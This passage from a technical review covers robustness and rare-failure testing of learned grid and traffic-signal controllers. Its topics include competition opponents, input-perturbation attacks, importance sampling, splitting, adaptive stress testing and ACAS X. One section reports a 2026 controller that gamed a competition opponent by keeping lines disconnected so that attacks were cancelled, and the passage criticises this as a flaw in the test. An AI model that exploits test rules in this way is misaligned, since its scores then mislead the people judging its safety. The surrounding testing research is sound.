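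An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 1% of hours are stormy, and a line has a 5% chance of failing in a stormy hour and a 0.01% chance in a calm one. The average is about 0.06%. If a simulator applies that average to two lines independently, both fail in the same hour about once in 320 years. If it draws the weather first and then uses the matching failure rate for each line, they do so about once in five years. As with the correlated wind farms, checking one line at a time would not reveal the difference.

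*Towards Simulation and Risk Assessment of Weather-Related Cascading Outages* (2017) takes the second approach, giving each line a failure rate that depends on the weather and on the temperature of the wire. A tester who does this should use the same weather to simulate wind and solar production. Otherwise a storm may bring down lines while the simulated wind farms produce power as if the wind were light.

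Defects in protective equipment also turn one fault into several losses. A *hidden failure* is a defect in a relay that has no effect until something else goes wrong. *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (Barnes and Mate, 2021) includes the case where a relay fails to disconnect its own faulty line, so backup relays further away have to do it. Those relays disconnect healthy equipment as well. If backup protection has to isolate an entire substation with five lines, the grid loses all five because of a fault that appears in the contingency list as one loss.

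*Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2022) represents these defects by choosing a random set of relays to be faulty. In a controller test, the simulator could choose the set at the start of each episode, and the defects would have no effect until a nearby fault exposed them. Choosing relays independently would still miss mistakes that many sites share, such as the settings at many Spanish plants that did not follow the rules before the 2025 blackout.

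### The opponent in the power network competitions

Grid2Op can also include an *opponent*, a program that disconnects lines while the controller is running the grid. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes one designed for the 2020 Learning to Run a Power Network competition. It disconnected one line for four hours in every 24-hour period, at a random time. Its chance of choosing a line was proportional to the line's present load divided by its average load. A line that usually carried 40% of its limit and now carried 80% was therefore twice as likely to be chosen as a line at its usual load.

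Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, state three principles for the opponent in the following year's competition, which also tested whether controllers could warn a human operator:

- It must not be so aggressive that the task becomes unrealistic.
- It should be as unpredictable as possible, so that controllers cannot adapt to its habits.
- It must be equally aggressive towards every entrant.

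They made the timing of attacks less predictable in 2021. In 2020, a controller that survived the day's attack was safe until the next period began. In 2021, attacks came at random times, averaging one a day, so about a third of days would have none and others several. Each lasted between two and eight hours. The opponent still targeted heavily loaded lines more often, but it attacked no line more than four times as often as any other. Every entrant faced attacks at the same times and for the same durations, but not necessarily on the same lines, because the loads depended on each controller's earlier actions.

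Both opponents were deliberately mild: they attacked one line at a time and could choose from only ten. In 2020, Omnes and colleagues chose lines that were also disconnected for planned maintenance, so controllers had already practised without them. A newer version of the opponent for the full 118-point grid can disconnect up to three lines at once, one in each of three areas, according to *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control in Power Grids* (2026).

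Omnes and colleagues then compared controllers from two 2020 competitions, only the later of which had an opponent. A score of 0 means a controller did as well as one that does nothing, and 80 means it completed every scenario.

| Controller | Trained with an opponent? | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agent | Yes | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| binbinchen | Yes | 63.97 | 52.42 |
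| lujixiang | Yes | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| zenghsh3 | No | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Only reconnects lines | Not trained | 25.75 | 10.76 |

The controller trained without an opponent lost two thirds of its score when tested against one, while the three trained with an opponent lost between 14% and 39%. But the first was the only strong controller in the comparison trained that way, and it came from an earlier competition. Omnes and colleagues decline to draw a firm conclusion from the scores.

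They also checked how well each controller had prepared for faults. At every step they simulated the loss of each attackable line, before the controller could respond, and counted the losses that caused no overload. Rl_agent did clearly best. The other two controllers trained with the opponent did no better than the program that only reconnects lines, so their competition scores probably came from good repairs rather than preparation. Even rl_agent was inconsistent. In one December scenario it survived a severe attack by taking 20 actions in four hours, then failed after another attack that, according to Marot and colleagues, a person could most probably have handled.

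### Can a controller learn its opponent?

A controller that trains against a fixed opponent may learn that opponent's attack pattern instead of learning to handle faults, so the organisers randomised the timing of attacks and the choice of line. Omnes and colleagues considered training an opponent to do as much damage as possible, but they would have needed a varied set of reliable controllers to train it against.

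In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained such an opponent by rewarding it for reducing the controller's reward. It could disconnect a line every 50 steps, or about every four hours. Rl_agent, the 2020 winner that had trained with the fixed opponent, survived all 864 steps of each test when there were no attacks. It survived 155 steps on average when attacks favoured loaded lines, and 7 steps against the learned opponent.

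They then took the winner of the earlier 2020 competition and gave separate copies of it extra training against different opponents. The table shows the average number of steps each copy survived, out of 864.

| Extra training against | No attacks | Random lines | Loaded lines | Learned opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random lines | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
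| Learned opponent | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

This is better evidence than the competition scores because all four rows start from the same controller. Training with random attacks helped against random attacks but not against the learned opponent. Training against the learned opponent helped in every column, including the one without attacks, but the best copy still lasted only 28 hours on average under learned attacks. It also faced the same opponent it had trained with, and a different opponent might have found other weaknesses.

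*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, November 2026) described a more direct way to exploit a fixed opponent. In the 2026 competition, the opponent cancelled an attack if any attackable line in the same region was already out of service. The paper's controller therefore kept one attackable line disconnected in each of the three regions whenever the grid was not too heavily loaded.

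Over 764 simulated weeks, the controller faced 62 attacks with this trick and 2,378 without it. It completed 706 weeks with the trick and 679 without, so most of its success came from other abilities. The difference in attacks is still a serious flaw in the test, because a storm can cause damage even when a line is already out, and a grid with three lines deliberately open has less redundancy to survive that damage.

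The rule also broke the principle of equal treatment, because controllers that quickly restored their lines were attacked more often. A controller that only reconnected lines faced 3,513 attacks and completed 92 weeks, while one that did nothing faced 1,226 and completed 152. Krame Kadurha and colleagues call for opponents that adapt their timing and targets. Until competitions adopt them, testers should at least report how many attacks each controller faced and repeat the test with an opponent whose rules the controller's developers have never seen.

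### Errors in what the controller sees

A *perturbation agent* changes only the measurements that reach the controller, whereas the faults described so far change the grid itself. If a sensor reports 65 MW on a line that carries 75 MW, the line still heats up from the full 75 MW.

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, built three such agents because the EU's AI Act requires robustness without specifying how to measure it.

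The *random agent* imitates failed sensors and bad data. At each step it introduces a new error with probability $p$. A fifth of the errors replace a value with zero, and the rest multiply it by a random factor. An error lasts six steps (half an hour) on average. About one value is wrong at any moment at $p = 20\%$, and about six are at $p = 100\%$.

The *gradient agent* attacks at every step. It moves each measurement slightly up and down to measure how the controller's preference for its best action changes, then shifts all the measurements in the directions that weaken that preference. It needs no access to the controller's internals, and it may change each value by at most 10%.

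The *learned agent* trains by reinforcement learning to reduce the controller's reward and decides at each step whether to attack. It can change values by up to 10% to steer the controller towards a particular action, or replace up to three values with zero or a very large number.

Tjhay and colleagues tested one controller, a published program that ships with Grid2Op's baseline models, on a 14-point grid. They averaged the results over 35 episodes of up to 28 days each. Their robustness measures compare runs with and without the perturbations:

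- total reward, and the number of steps before the grid fails
- reward per action, which falls if the controller takes many unnecessary actions
- how many decisions change, and how similar the new action is to the original
- which measurements are most likely to change a decision when the agent alters them.

Their recovery measures track how long and how far the reward falls, how long it takes to rise again, how often this happens, and the total difference between the two reward curves. They also compare the state of the grid with its state in the undisturbed run.

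Reward and survival stayed above 90% of normal under the random and gradient agents, except under the random agent at $p = 100\%$. Under the random agent, reward per action fell much further than reward or survival because the controller took more actions to earn a similar reward. Under the gradient agent, it rose above 120% of normal. All three measures fell below 30% of normal under the learned agent.

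| Perturbation agent | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | Similarity of changed actions (1 = identical) | Drops in reward per 1,000 steps | Steps for the grid state to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, $p = 20\%$ | 6.1 | 0.005 | 0.64 | 331 |
| Random, $p = 100\%$ | 33.7 | 0.004 | 0.84 | 304 |
| Gradient | 1.7 | 0.240 | 0.62 | 452 |
| Learned | 53.4 | 0.025 | 0.38 | 1,057 |

The learned agent changed only about one decision in twenty. The random agent at full strength changed one in thirty and did far less damage. The harm seems to depend heavily on which decisions change and when, so a tester who reported only the share of changed decisions would miss most of the difference in damage.

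The recovery measures also need careful interpretation. The grid failed soonest under the learned agent, even though that agent caused the fewest drops in reward per 1,000 steps. The low number of drops doesn't show that the controller coped well, because a blackout ends the episode before any recovery can begin. Recovery times are meaningful only alongside the share of episodes that ended in a blackout. The recovery phase also ends at the highest reward after the low point, which may not be when the controller returned to normal.

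### Is a 10% limit realistic?

Tjhay and colleagues took the 10% limit from earlier work by Zheng and others, who stated that a control room's checks cannot detect changes up to that size. The checking program, called a *state estimator*, compares the measurements with one another and with the power-flow equations, and flags values that do not fit. Detection therefore depends on whether the false values fit, which their size does not reliably indicate.

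Suppose an attacker lowers only the reading for the triangle's direct line by 10%, from 60 to 54 MW. The lines then appear to carry 6 MW less than the 90 MW the station produces, and an estimator with accurate meters could notice. If the attacker lowers every reading by 10%, the values are 81, 54 and 27 MW, which add up exactly. In the DC approximation, readings lowered by 30% would add up just as well. The main obstacle to lowering every reading is that the attacker needs access to many more meters.

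A 10% error could also hide an overload. A line at 105% of its limit would appear to be at 94.5%, so the controller might not act before a relay disconnected the line.

The learned agent could go outside the limit by setting inputs to zero or to very large values. A simple plausibility check would catch many of these attacks, but the published averages do not separate them from the subtle ones. The fall below 30% is therefore good evidence that this controller needs an input filter, but weaker evidence that it would fail with one. Repeating the test with a state estimator between the perturbation agent and the controller would settle whether the controller still fails.

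Other researchers have chosen similar limits for practical reasons. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) sets the size at 0.1 to challenge the controller without creating unrealistic states. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) allows only 5%. On a task from the power network competitions, its gradient-based attack cut a learned controller's average reward by 79%, while random noise of the same size cut it by 17%. The controller was already weak, surviving only 18 steps on average without any attack.

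Their voltage-control test on a 39-point grid is more informative because it includes a conventional controller. The attack multiplied the average penalty of two learned controllers by more than five. The conventional controller, which optimised its actions with a DC model of the grid, started from a similar or smaller penalty, and the attack raised it by about 70%.

A gradient-based attack did much more damage here than in Tjhay and colleagues' test, even though it could change values by twice as much in their test. Chen and colleagues noticed that their competition controller gave its best few actions almost equal scores, so a small error could change its choice. The controller on the 14-point grid may have had larger gaps between its scores, or it may have done nothing most of the time. Tjhay and colleagues tested only one controller on one small grid, so their results cannot distinguish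 these explanations or show how other controllers would perform. Their measures are easier to reuse than their percentages, but the measures do not specify the values a controller must reach to pass.

### Disturbances for traffic signals

Tests of traffic signal controllers need the same two kinds of disturbance. Crashes and road closures change the traffic itself, while failed detectors and false vehicle reports change only what the controller observes.

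A failed detector may report a car that never leaves, which wastes green time, or a street that is always empty. A false empty reading is more dangerous if the controller has no maximum green time, because cars in the side street could wait indefinitely while every measurement looked normal. Rodrigues and Azevedo simulated sensor failures, demand surges and incidents in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019). *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) notes that they worked with a single junction and made their controller more resilient by hiding some inputs during training and using historical patterns.

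*Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control* (2023) reviews similar work, in which controllers trained with sensor failures handled them well on small networks. Some improved travel times even when they detected only a small share of vehicles. Another common remedy is to estimate the missing values, but this does not help with a surge in demand. Testers should also include failures the controller did not train on, because a controller trained with missing readings may still act on false readings from a detector stuck at a plausible value.

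A crash reduces how many cars a road can carry. Suppose a street has two lanes, each able to carry 1,800 cars an hour while the light is green. If the light is green half the time, the street can pass 1,800 cars an hour. If a crash blocks one lane, it can pass only 900, and with 1,200 arriving the queue grows by 300 an hour. After half an hour, the queue has grown by 150 cars, which fill both lanes for more than 500 metres, probably past the previous junction.

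The position of the crash matters as much as its size. If it blocks the road just beyond the junction, cars waiting at the light cannot move even on green. A controller that gives green to the longest queue will then keep giving it to the blocked street, holding up the cross traffic without clearing the queue. Scenarios should therefore place crashes both before and after junctions. In longer closures, simulated drivers must also be able to change routes, or the queue will form in the wrong place.

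False vehicle reports can mislead traffic-light controllers that use positions sent by cars or phones. A tester can imitate such reports by adding cars to the controller's observations but not to the simulated traffic. Twenty invented cars on an empty side street could keep its light green while traffic builds up on the main road. Comparing the reports with readings from a working detector in the road would expose the false ones.

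Physical disturbances and bad data often occur together. The queue behind a crash may stand on a detector, which then reports continuous demand, and a storm that cuts power lines may also cut the communication links that carry their measurements. If a tester simulates the crash in one episode and the bad detector data in another, the controller is never tested on a blocked road while its measurements are wrong.

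## Searching for rare failures and estimating their probability

Random faults and attacks may never produce the combination that makes a good controller fail, so testers also search for failures deliberately. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most probable failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

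Finding a failure, finding the most probable failure, and estimating the total probability of failure are different tasks, but the result of one is easily mistaken for the result of another. Suppose one sequence of faults, with a probability of 1 in a million per week, makes a controller black out the grid, and 10,000 other sequences do the same with a probability of 1 in 100 million each. A developer who wants a failure to fix can use any of them. A search for the most probable failure returns the 1-in-a-million sequence. A regulator would need the total probability of a blackout in a given week, which is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the probability of that sequence.

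### What plain random sampling costs

The simplest way to estimate the probability of failure is to sample scenarios at their real-world frequencies and calculate the fraction that fail. Testing a few hand-picked extremes takes fewer simulations, but *Predicting Fault-Ride-Through Probability of Inverter-Dominated Power Grids using Machine Learning* (2024) warns that it can make a grid look more stable than it is, because a smaller fault sometimes does more damage than a larger one. The paper adds that ENTSO-E now requires probabilistic stability studies, which sample many faults at random.

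If the true failure probability is $p$ and the test has $n$ runs, the relative standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

The product $np$ is the expected number of failures, so reducing the error to 10% requires observing about 100 failures. If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, that takes about a million runs. If each run simulates one week and takes 75 seconds, the limit in the 2020 power network competition, a million runs would take more than two years on one processor, or most of a day on 1,000 processors.

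Often a test produces no failures. If the controller fails with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3. This gives the *rule of three*, which says that after $n$ runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about $3/n$. A controller that completed all 24 test weeks of the 2020 competition could therefore still fail in about 12% of such weeks. Showing at the same confidence level that it fails in fewer than 1 week in 10,000 would require about 30,000 weeks without a failure. If developers retrain the controller after a failure, the count starts again, because the earlier runs tested different software.

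### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and corrects for this with weights. Let $f(x)$ be the real probability of scenario $x$, $g(x)$ the probability with which the tester draws it, and $I(x)$ equal to 1 if the controller fails and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is

$$P = \sum_x I(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x I(x)\,\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\,g(x)$$

The second sum is the average of $I(x)\,f(x)/g(x)$ over scenarios drawn from $g$. The tester therefore gives each failure the weight $w = f/g$, adds up the weights and divides by the number of runs.

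For example, suppose each of two lines has a 1% chance of failing in a storm, independently, and the controller can handle the loss of either line but not both. The true probability of a blackout is 1 in 10,000. If the tester raises each line's chance of failure to 50%, a quarter of the runs end in a blackout, each with the weight $(0.01/0.5)^2 = 0.0004$. In 300 runs there will be about 75 blackouts, which gives an estimate of $75 \times 0.0004 / 300$, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Getting the same precision with the original 1% chances would take about a million runs.

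Now suppose a software fault with a probability of 0.05% also causes a blackout by itself, and the tester has not thought to make it more common. The true probability of a blackout is then 6 in 10,000. In 86% of such tests, the fault never occurs in the 300 runs, so the tester reports about 1 in 10,000 with an error of 10%. If the fault occurs in a run where neither line failed, that run has a weight of 3.9 and pushes the estimate above 1%, which is more than 20 times too high. The method is correct on average over many repetitions, but the tester runs it only once. A separate set of 10,000 plain runs would be a useful check, because it would contain about six blackouts instead of the one expected from the estimate.

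One way to choose $g$ is the *cross-entropy method*. The tester draws a batch of runs, keeps the most dangerous 1% to 20%, shifts $g$ towards them and repeats. Corso and colleagues also describe a method for learned systems that uses earlier versions of the system, which fail more often, to learn where failures occur. It depends on the final version failing in related ways, so it could miss a weakness that appeared late in training.

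### Probabilities below 1 in 10²²

*Importance sampling the union of rare events* (Owen, Maximov and Chertkov, 2018) applies importance sampling to a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 points. Production and consumption at 326 of them vary randomly, following a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The grid counts as failed if the voltage angle differs by more than a set limit between the two ends of any line, and the model has 5,772 of these failure conditions.

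Their method starts by calculating the exact probability of each condition and adding these up to get $\bar\mu$, which counts some cases more than once. It then picks a condition at random, in proportion to its probability, and draws a state of the grid in which that limit is broken. If $S(x_i)$ is the number of limits broken in draw $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\bar\mu}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{S(x_i)}$$

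Dividing by $S$ removes the double counting. For example, if two limits always broke together, $\bar\mu$ would be twice the true probability, and every draw would contribute $\bar\mu/2$.

With a limit of 45 degrees and 10,000 samples, the estimated probability was $3.7 \times 10^{-23}$, with a standard error of 0.24%. Plain sampling would need more than $10^{24}$ runs to get within 10%. However, this is less impressive than it sounds because two bounds that need no sampling already put the probability between $3.6 \times 10^{-23}$ and $4.2 \times 10^{-23}$.

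The Gaussian assumption and the DC approximation together make this possible. Each angle difference is then a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too. A formula gives its probability of passing the limit, and a program can draw directly from the failing cases. The sampler also works for other distributions if the tester knows the probability of each type of failure and can draw cases of it. A learned controller usually makes both impossible, because its switching changes the flows in ways that no simple formula describes.

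The estimate also describes the model much better than it describes Poland's real grid. It implies that if the grid drew new conditions every hour, the first failure would take on average about 200 million times the age of the universe, and almost any cause of failure the model leaves out is more probable than that.

Owen and colleagues also report how rare-event estimates can go wrong. On 200 artificial problems, a competing method usually gave answers below a known lower bound, in one case by a factor of more than $10^{30}$. Their own method gave a standard error of zero for a European grid with an unrealistically loose limit, because none of the 10,000 samples broke two limits at once. By the rule of three, the true share of such samples could still be as high as 3 in 10,000.

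In *Rare-Event Simulation for Distribution Networks* (Blanchet, Li and Nakayama, 2018), regions that run short pass their unmet demand to their neighbours, and an optimisation program keeps the total unmet demand small. Blanchet and colleagues prove that when supplies are large, the network most probably fails because a single region runs short, the one with the least supply relative to the variability of its demand. Their sampler therefore makes at least one region run short in every simulation. This model is closer to a controlled grid, but it still assumes Gaussian demand and lines with unlimited capacity.

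### Sampling a cascade stage by stage

A large cascade is improbable because it needs many unlikely outages in a row. In *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2016) make each of these outages somewhat more likely in the simulation. At each stage, every component's probability of failing depends on the current state of the grid. They multiply that probability by a factor $\eta$, up to a maximum, and correct the run's weight to compensate. With $\eta = 2$, each outage roughly halves the weight.

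They tested this on a 300-point grid with 24,000 MW of load. In 50,000 plain runs, no cascade cut off more than 1,000 MW. In 2,000 weighted runs with the same model, some cut off as much as 1,400 MW, at an estimated probability of nearly $10^{-8}$. Below 1,000 MW the two methods' estimates agreed, which is good evidence that the weights were correct in that range, but plain sampling cannot check the estimates above it.

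Choosing $\eta$ involves a trade-off. At $\eta = 2$ the runs included losses above 2,000 MW, but estimates for losses below 600 MW were less precise than with plain sampling. On a real provincial grid in China with 52,000 MW of load, 2,000 plain runs produced no losses above 4,000 MW, while 2,000 weighted runs gave estimates for losses up to 6,000 MW. Guo and colleagues report the variance of these estimates, but variance shrinks with the probability itself, so a small variance does not show that an estimate is precise. A tester should also check the relative error and how much of the total weight comes from the few heaviest runs.

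A tester could put a learned controller between the stages. The method assumes that the next stage depends only on the current state, so that state would have to include the controller's memory.

The dynamic screening method of Almada and colleagues, described earlier, uses the cross-entropy method to find line faults that overload other equipment within seconds. It first samples faults with every line equally likely to fail and an average duration of 0.1 seconds, then shifts both distributions towards harmful cases. The reported runs took less time than plain sampling, but Almada and colleagues note that they have not shown equal precision or a complete update in real time. Their probabilities apply once a fault has happened, so they do not measure the risk of a blackout, which also depends on how often faults occur.

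### Splitting

*Splitting* breaks a rare failure into steps that are each fairly likely once the previous one has happened. The tester defines levels of danger, such as a first overload, the loss of one line, the loss of three lines and a blackout. Whenever a run reaches a new level, the simulator saves its state, and the next batch of runs starts from the saved states with new random events. The estimated probability of the failure is the share of the first batch that reaches the first level, multiplied by the share of each later batch that reaches the next level.

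If 10% of the runs started at each level reach the next, the estimated probability of a blackout four levels away is $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 runs per level, the standard error is about 19% of the estimate, provided the runs are nearly independent. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 runs, instead of 4,000, to match that. The error is often larger because many late runs may descend from the same few early ones.

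The simulator must be able to save and restore the full state of a run, including the controller's memory. Corso and colleagues describe a version that avoids this requirement. It keeps the complete list of disturbances from each dangerous run, makes small random changes to the list, and simulates the run again from the start.

Poorly chosen levels can steer the search away from real failures. A search with levels based on line overloads, for example, would have missed the overvoltage that caused the Iberian blackout. According to Guo and colleagues, researchers have used splitting to simulate blackouts, but each step may need a huge number of runs on a large grid.

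### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure. It treats the test as a decision problem with the roles reversed: a learning program chooses the disturbances, and the controller is part of its environment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give this program the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

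Here $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$, and $d$ measures how far the run stayed from failure. For aircraft, $d$ is the closest distance between them, and for a grid it could be the smallest margin on any line. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if $R_E$ is large enough, the program first searches for a failure and then for a more probable one.

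Suppose a blackout follows either from two line faults with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each or from one transformer fault with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities total −13.8 for the line faults and −9.2 for the transformer fault, so the program earns a higher reward for the transformer fault. An opponent rewarded only for damage would earn the same reward for either.

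The tester does not need to see inside the controller. Lee and colleagues let the search choose random seeds, the numbers from which a simulator generates its random events. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the search can return to an earlier state by replaying the seeds that led there. It builds a tree of seeds and mostly explores promising branches, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. The controller must also behave the same way in every replay, which could be a problem for a language-model agent whose answers vary.

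A search of this kind finds the mode of the failure distribution, its single most probable point (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023, *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*). It does not estimate the total probability of failure, and it cannot prove that a controller is safe. Such a proof requires formal methods, which usually work only on simplified models.

### The tests of ACAS X

ACAS X is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace TCAS. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X and counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

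The tests with two aircraft used 100 starting positions drawn from a statistical model based on US radar data. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. The pilots always obeyed instructions, five seconds after the first and three seconds after later ones, and the sensors had no errors. With 2,000 iterations per encounter, the search found failures in 18 of the 100 encounters, while random sampling with the same computing time found none. In a separate test with three aircraft, the search found failures in 25 of 100 encounters.

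These shares are not failure rates, because the starting positions made a near collision likely and the search then chose the worst manoeuvres it could find. The search found no failure in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, either because none was possible or because it missed one.

The failures were more useful. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so a pilot who had been told to climb began the climb below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it for both systems.

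Lee and colleagues also ran a *differential* test, which looks for cases where one system fails and another does not. Two simulators receive the same seeds, and the search rewards runs in which the first system fails and the second stays well clear. In each direction, they searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best runs from each encounter, for a total of 27,000.

| System that fails while the other succeeds | Failing runs | Encounters they came from |
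|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | 39 | 22 |

Runs from the same encounter tend to resemble each other, so the number of encounters, rather than the number of runs, is the better evidence that ACAS X is safer. The test also showed that the new design can leave too little time to react when aircraft are climbing or descending fast, because it warns later to avoid unnecessary alerts. Grid operators could use the same kind of test before installing a new version of a controller, to find situations that the old version handled better.

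### Few uses on grids or traffic signals

Corso and colleagues name cars and aircraft as the main applications of these searches, but the method is still spreading. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing to ships' systems. Full applications to grid controllers are hard to find, and applications to traffic signals are even harder to find.

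The closest work on grids mostly leaves out the probability of the disturbances, as Pan and colleagues did with their learned opponent. *Discovery of False Data Injection Attacks on Power Grid Frequency Controllers* (2023) reports that a learning program found the most effective false data to feed the controllers that keep a grid's frequency steady. Leaving out probability makes sense for attacks, because attackers choose the most damaging option, but not for storms or worn equipment. Grid researchers call the most probable pattern of demand and wind that breaks a limit an *instanton*, and have calculated instantons since at least 2011. Most of that work concerns the network itself, without a learned controller. Solar Daily describes a newer project by Dawson and Fan at MIT, who, after the Texas blackout of 2021, began looking for ways to predict failures of automated systems.

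Searching for failures would also be harder in a grid test, because a simulated week has 2,016 steps, whereas an ACAS X encounter had at most 50. Testers could shorten episodes by starting them a few hours before a storm or an evening peak, but they would then miss failures that begin with a mistake days earlier.

### Blackout records do not settle the tail

All these estimates rely on assumed probabilities for the disturbances, and if those are wrong, the estimates can be wrong even when the sampling error is small. In the earlier example of two lines in a storm, treating their failures as independent changed the calculated rate of double failures from once in five years to once in 320 years, and importance sampling could estimate either rate to within 1%.

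Data from normal conditions may not reveal such a mistake. For a Gaussian distribution, the chance of exceeding the mean by more than two standard deviations is 2.3%. For a heavier-tailed distribution, Student's t with four degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, it is 2.4%. Telling the two apart at that level would take a great many observations. At ten standard deviations, the chances are about 8 in $10^{24}$ for the Gaussian and 7 in 100,000 for the Student's t. If the Gaussian assumption in the Polish example is wrong, the estimated probability of a rare failure could therefore be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

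Testers could try to check the simulated tail against real blackouts, but Guo and colleagues note that records of these are scarce. They cite Cornforth (2009), who analyzed 23 years of electrical disturbances and found a long tail, meaning that very large events are much more common than a bell curve would predict.

Historical records leave the frequency of very large blackouts uncertain. Suppose, for example, that a large grid had 100 blackouts above 300 MW in 20 years, and that the share larger than $s$ MW follows the power law $(300/s)^\alpha$. If the best estimate of $\alpha$ is 1, its standard error is 0.1, so the 95% range is about 0.8 to 1.2. A blackout above 30,000 MW, about the size of the Iberian one, would then happen on average every 8 years if $\alpha$ is 0.8 and every 50 years if it is 1.2. These estimates also assume that the power law holds for blackouts larger than any on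 record. If $\alpha$ is 1, blackouts ten times larger are ten times rarer, so the rare large ones contribute as much to the average loss as the common small ones. A test that never samples the large ones will therefore underestimate the average loss.

Records of individual line faults are much richer than records of blackouts and can be used to estimate the probability of a blackout. Testers are still uncertain how often faults coincide and how people respond to them. Lee and colleagues based their pilot model on a large body of radar data, but their simulator left out the early traffic alerts that warn pilots, so they judged that sudden aggressive manoeuvres were even rarer than the model predicted.

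### When a ranking survives wrong probabilities

A common reply is that a test may still rank two controllers correctly when both of its failure probabilities are wrong. The published comparisons of ACAS X and TCAS support this. Lee and colleagues quote results for three sets of simulated encounters:

| Encounters simulated | Near collisions with TCAS | Near collisions with ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
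| 5,956,128 | 0.0218% | 0.0174% | 20% |
| 75,173,906 | 0.0436% | 0.0363% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 4.11% | 1.87% | 54% |

The estimated risk with ACAS X differs by a factor of more than 100 between the three sets. It is lower than with TCAS in all of them, but the size of the improvement varies widely.

Whether a ranking survives depends on where the controllers fail. The difference between their failure probabilities is

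$$P_A - P_B = P(\text{only A fails}) - P(\text{only B fails})$$

If system A never fails in a scenario that system B survives, A is at least as safe as B, however likely each scenario is. Otherwise, B is safer under some set of probabilities. The differential test found that each system failed in some scenarios that the other survived, so TCAS could in principle be safer in an airspace with enough fast climbs and descents.

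For a grid, suppose controller A fails in 2% of stormy weeks and 0.1% of other weeks, and controller B fails in 1% and 0.4%. A is safer as long as fewer than 23% of weeks are stormy. If the estimate from past records is that 5% of weeks are stormy, the true share could be four times as high and A would still be safer, although its failure probability would more than double. If the estimate is 20%, the ranking is very uncertain, because a slightly higher true share would make B safer.

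In the grid tests described earlier, some rankings held across tests and others changed. The copy that Pan and colleagues trained against the learned opponent came first in every test, but the copies trained against attacks on random lines and on loaded lines swapped places from test to test. In the 2020 competition scores, lujixiang and rl_agent also swapped places depending on whether there was an opponent.

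Testers who use importance sampling can check whether a ranking of two controllers holds under different fault rates without running new simulations, because they can reweight the existing runs. In the two-line example, raising each line's failure rate from 1% to 2% changes the weight of a blackout from 0.0004 to 0.0016 and the estimate from 1 to 4 in 10,000. A tester can recalculate both controllers' results for every plausible set of fault rates and report the rates at which the ranking changes. The original runs have to include enough of the scenarios that the new rates make common, or the result will depend on a few runs with large weights.

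## Modelling the human operator

A controller that hands difficult situations to a person is only as safe as that person's response. If operators step in only after a warning, the probability of a blackout is

$$P(\text{blackout}) = P(\text{needs help})\,\left[1 - P(\text{useful warning})\,P(\text{rescue after warning})\right]$$

Suppose a controller meets a situation it cannot handle in one week out of 100. It gives the operator a useful warning 60% of the time, and a warned operator prevents a blackout 90% of the time. Together they prevent 54% of the blackouts that would otherwise occur, leaving about one every 217 weeks.

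The last two probabilities also affect each other. A controller that warns constantly will rarely miss a failure, but its operators will learn to ignore the warnings.

### Three ways operators go wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a computer's advice without checking it enough, or to overlook a problem because the computer did not report it. Suppose a controller makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are dangerous. An operator who accepts everything makes the right choice 90 times. A more careful operator who rejects 6 of the dangerous recommendations and 10 of the good ones makes the right choice 86 times, but lets through 4 dangerous actions instead of 10. Testers should therefore report how often operators accept dangerous recommendations separately from how often they reject good ones.

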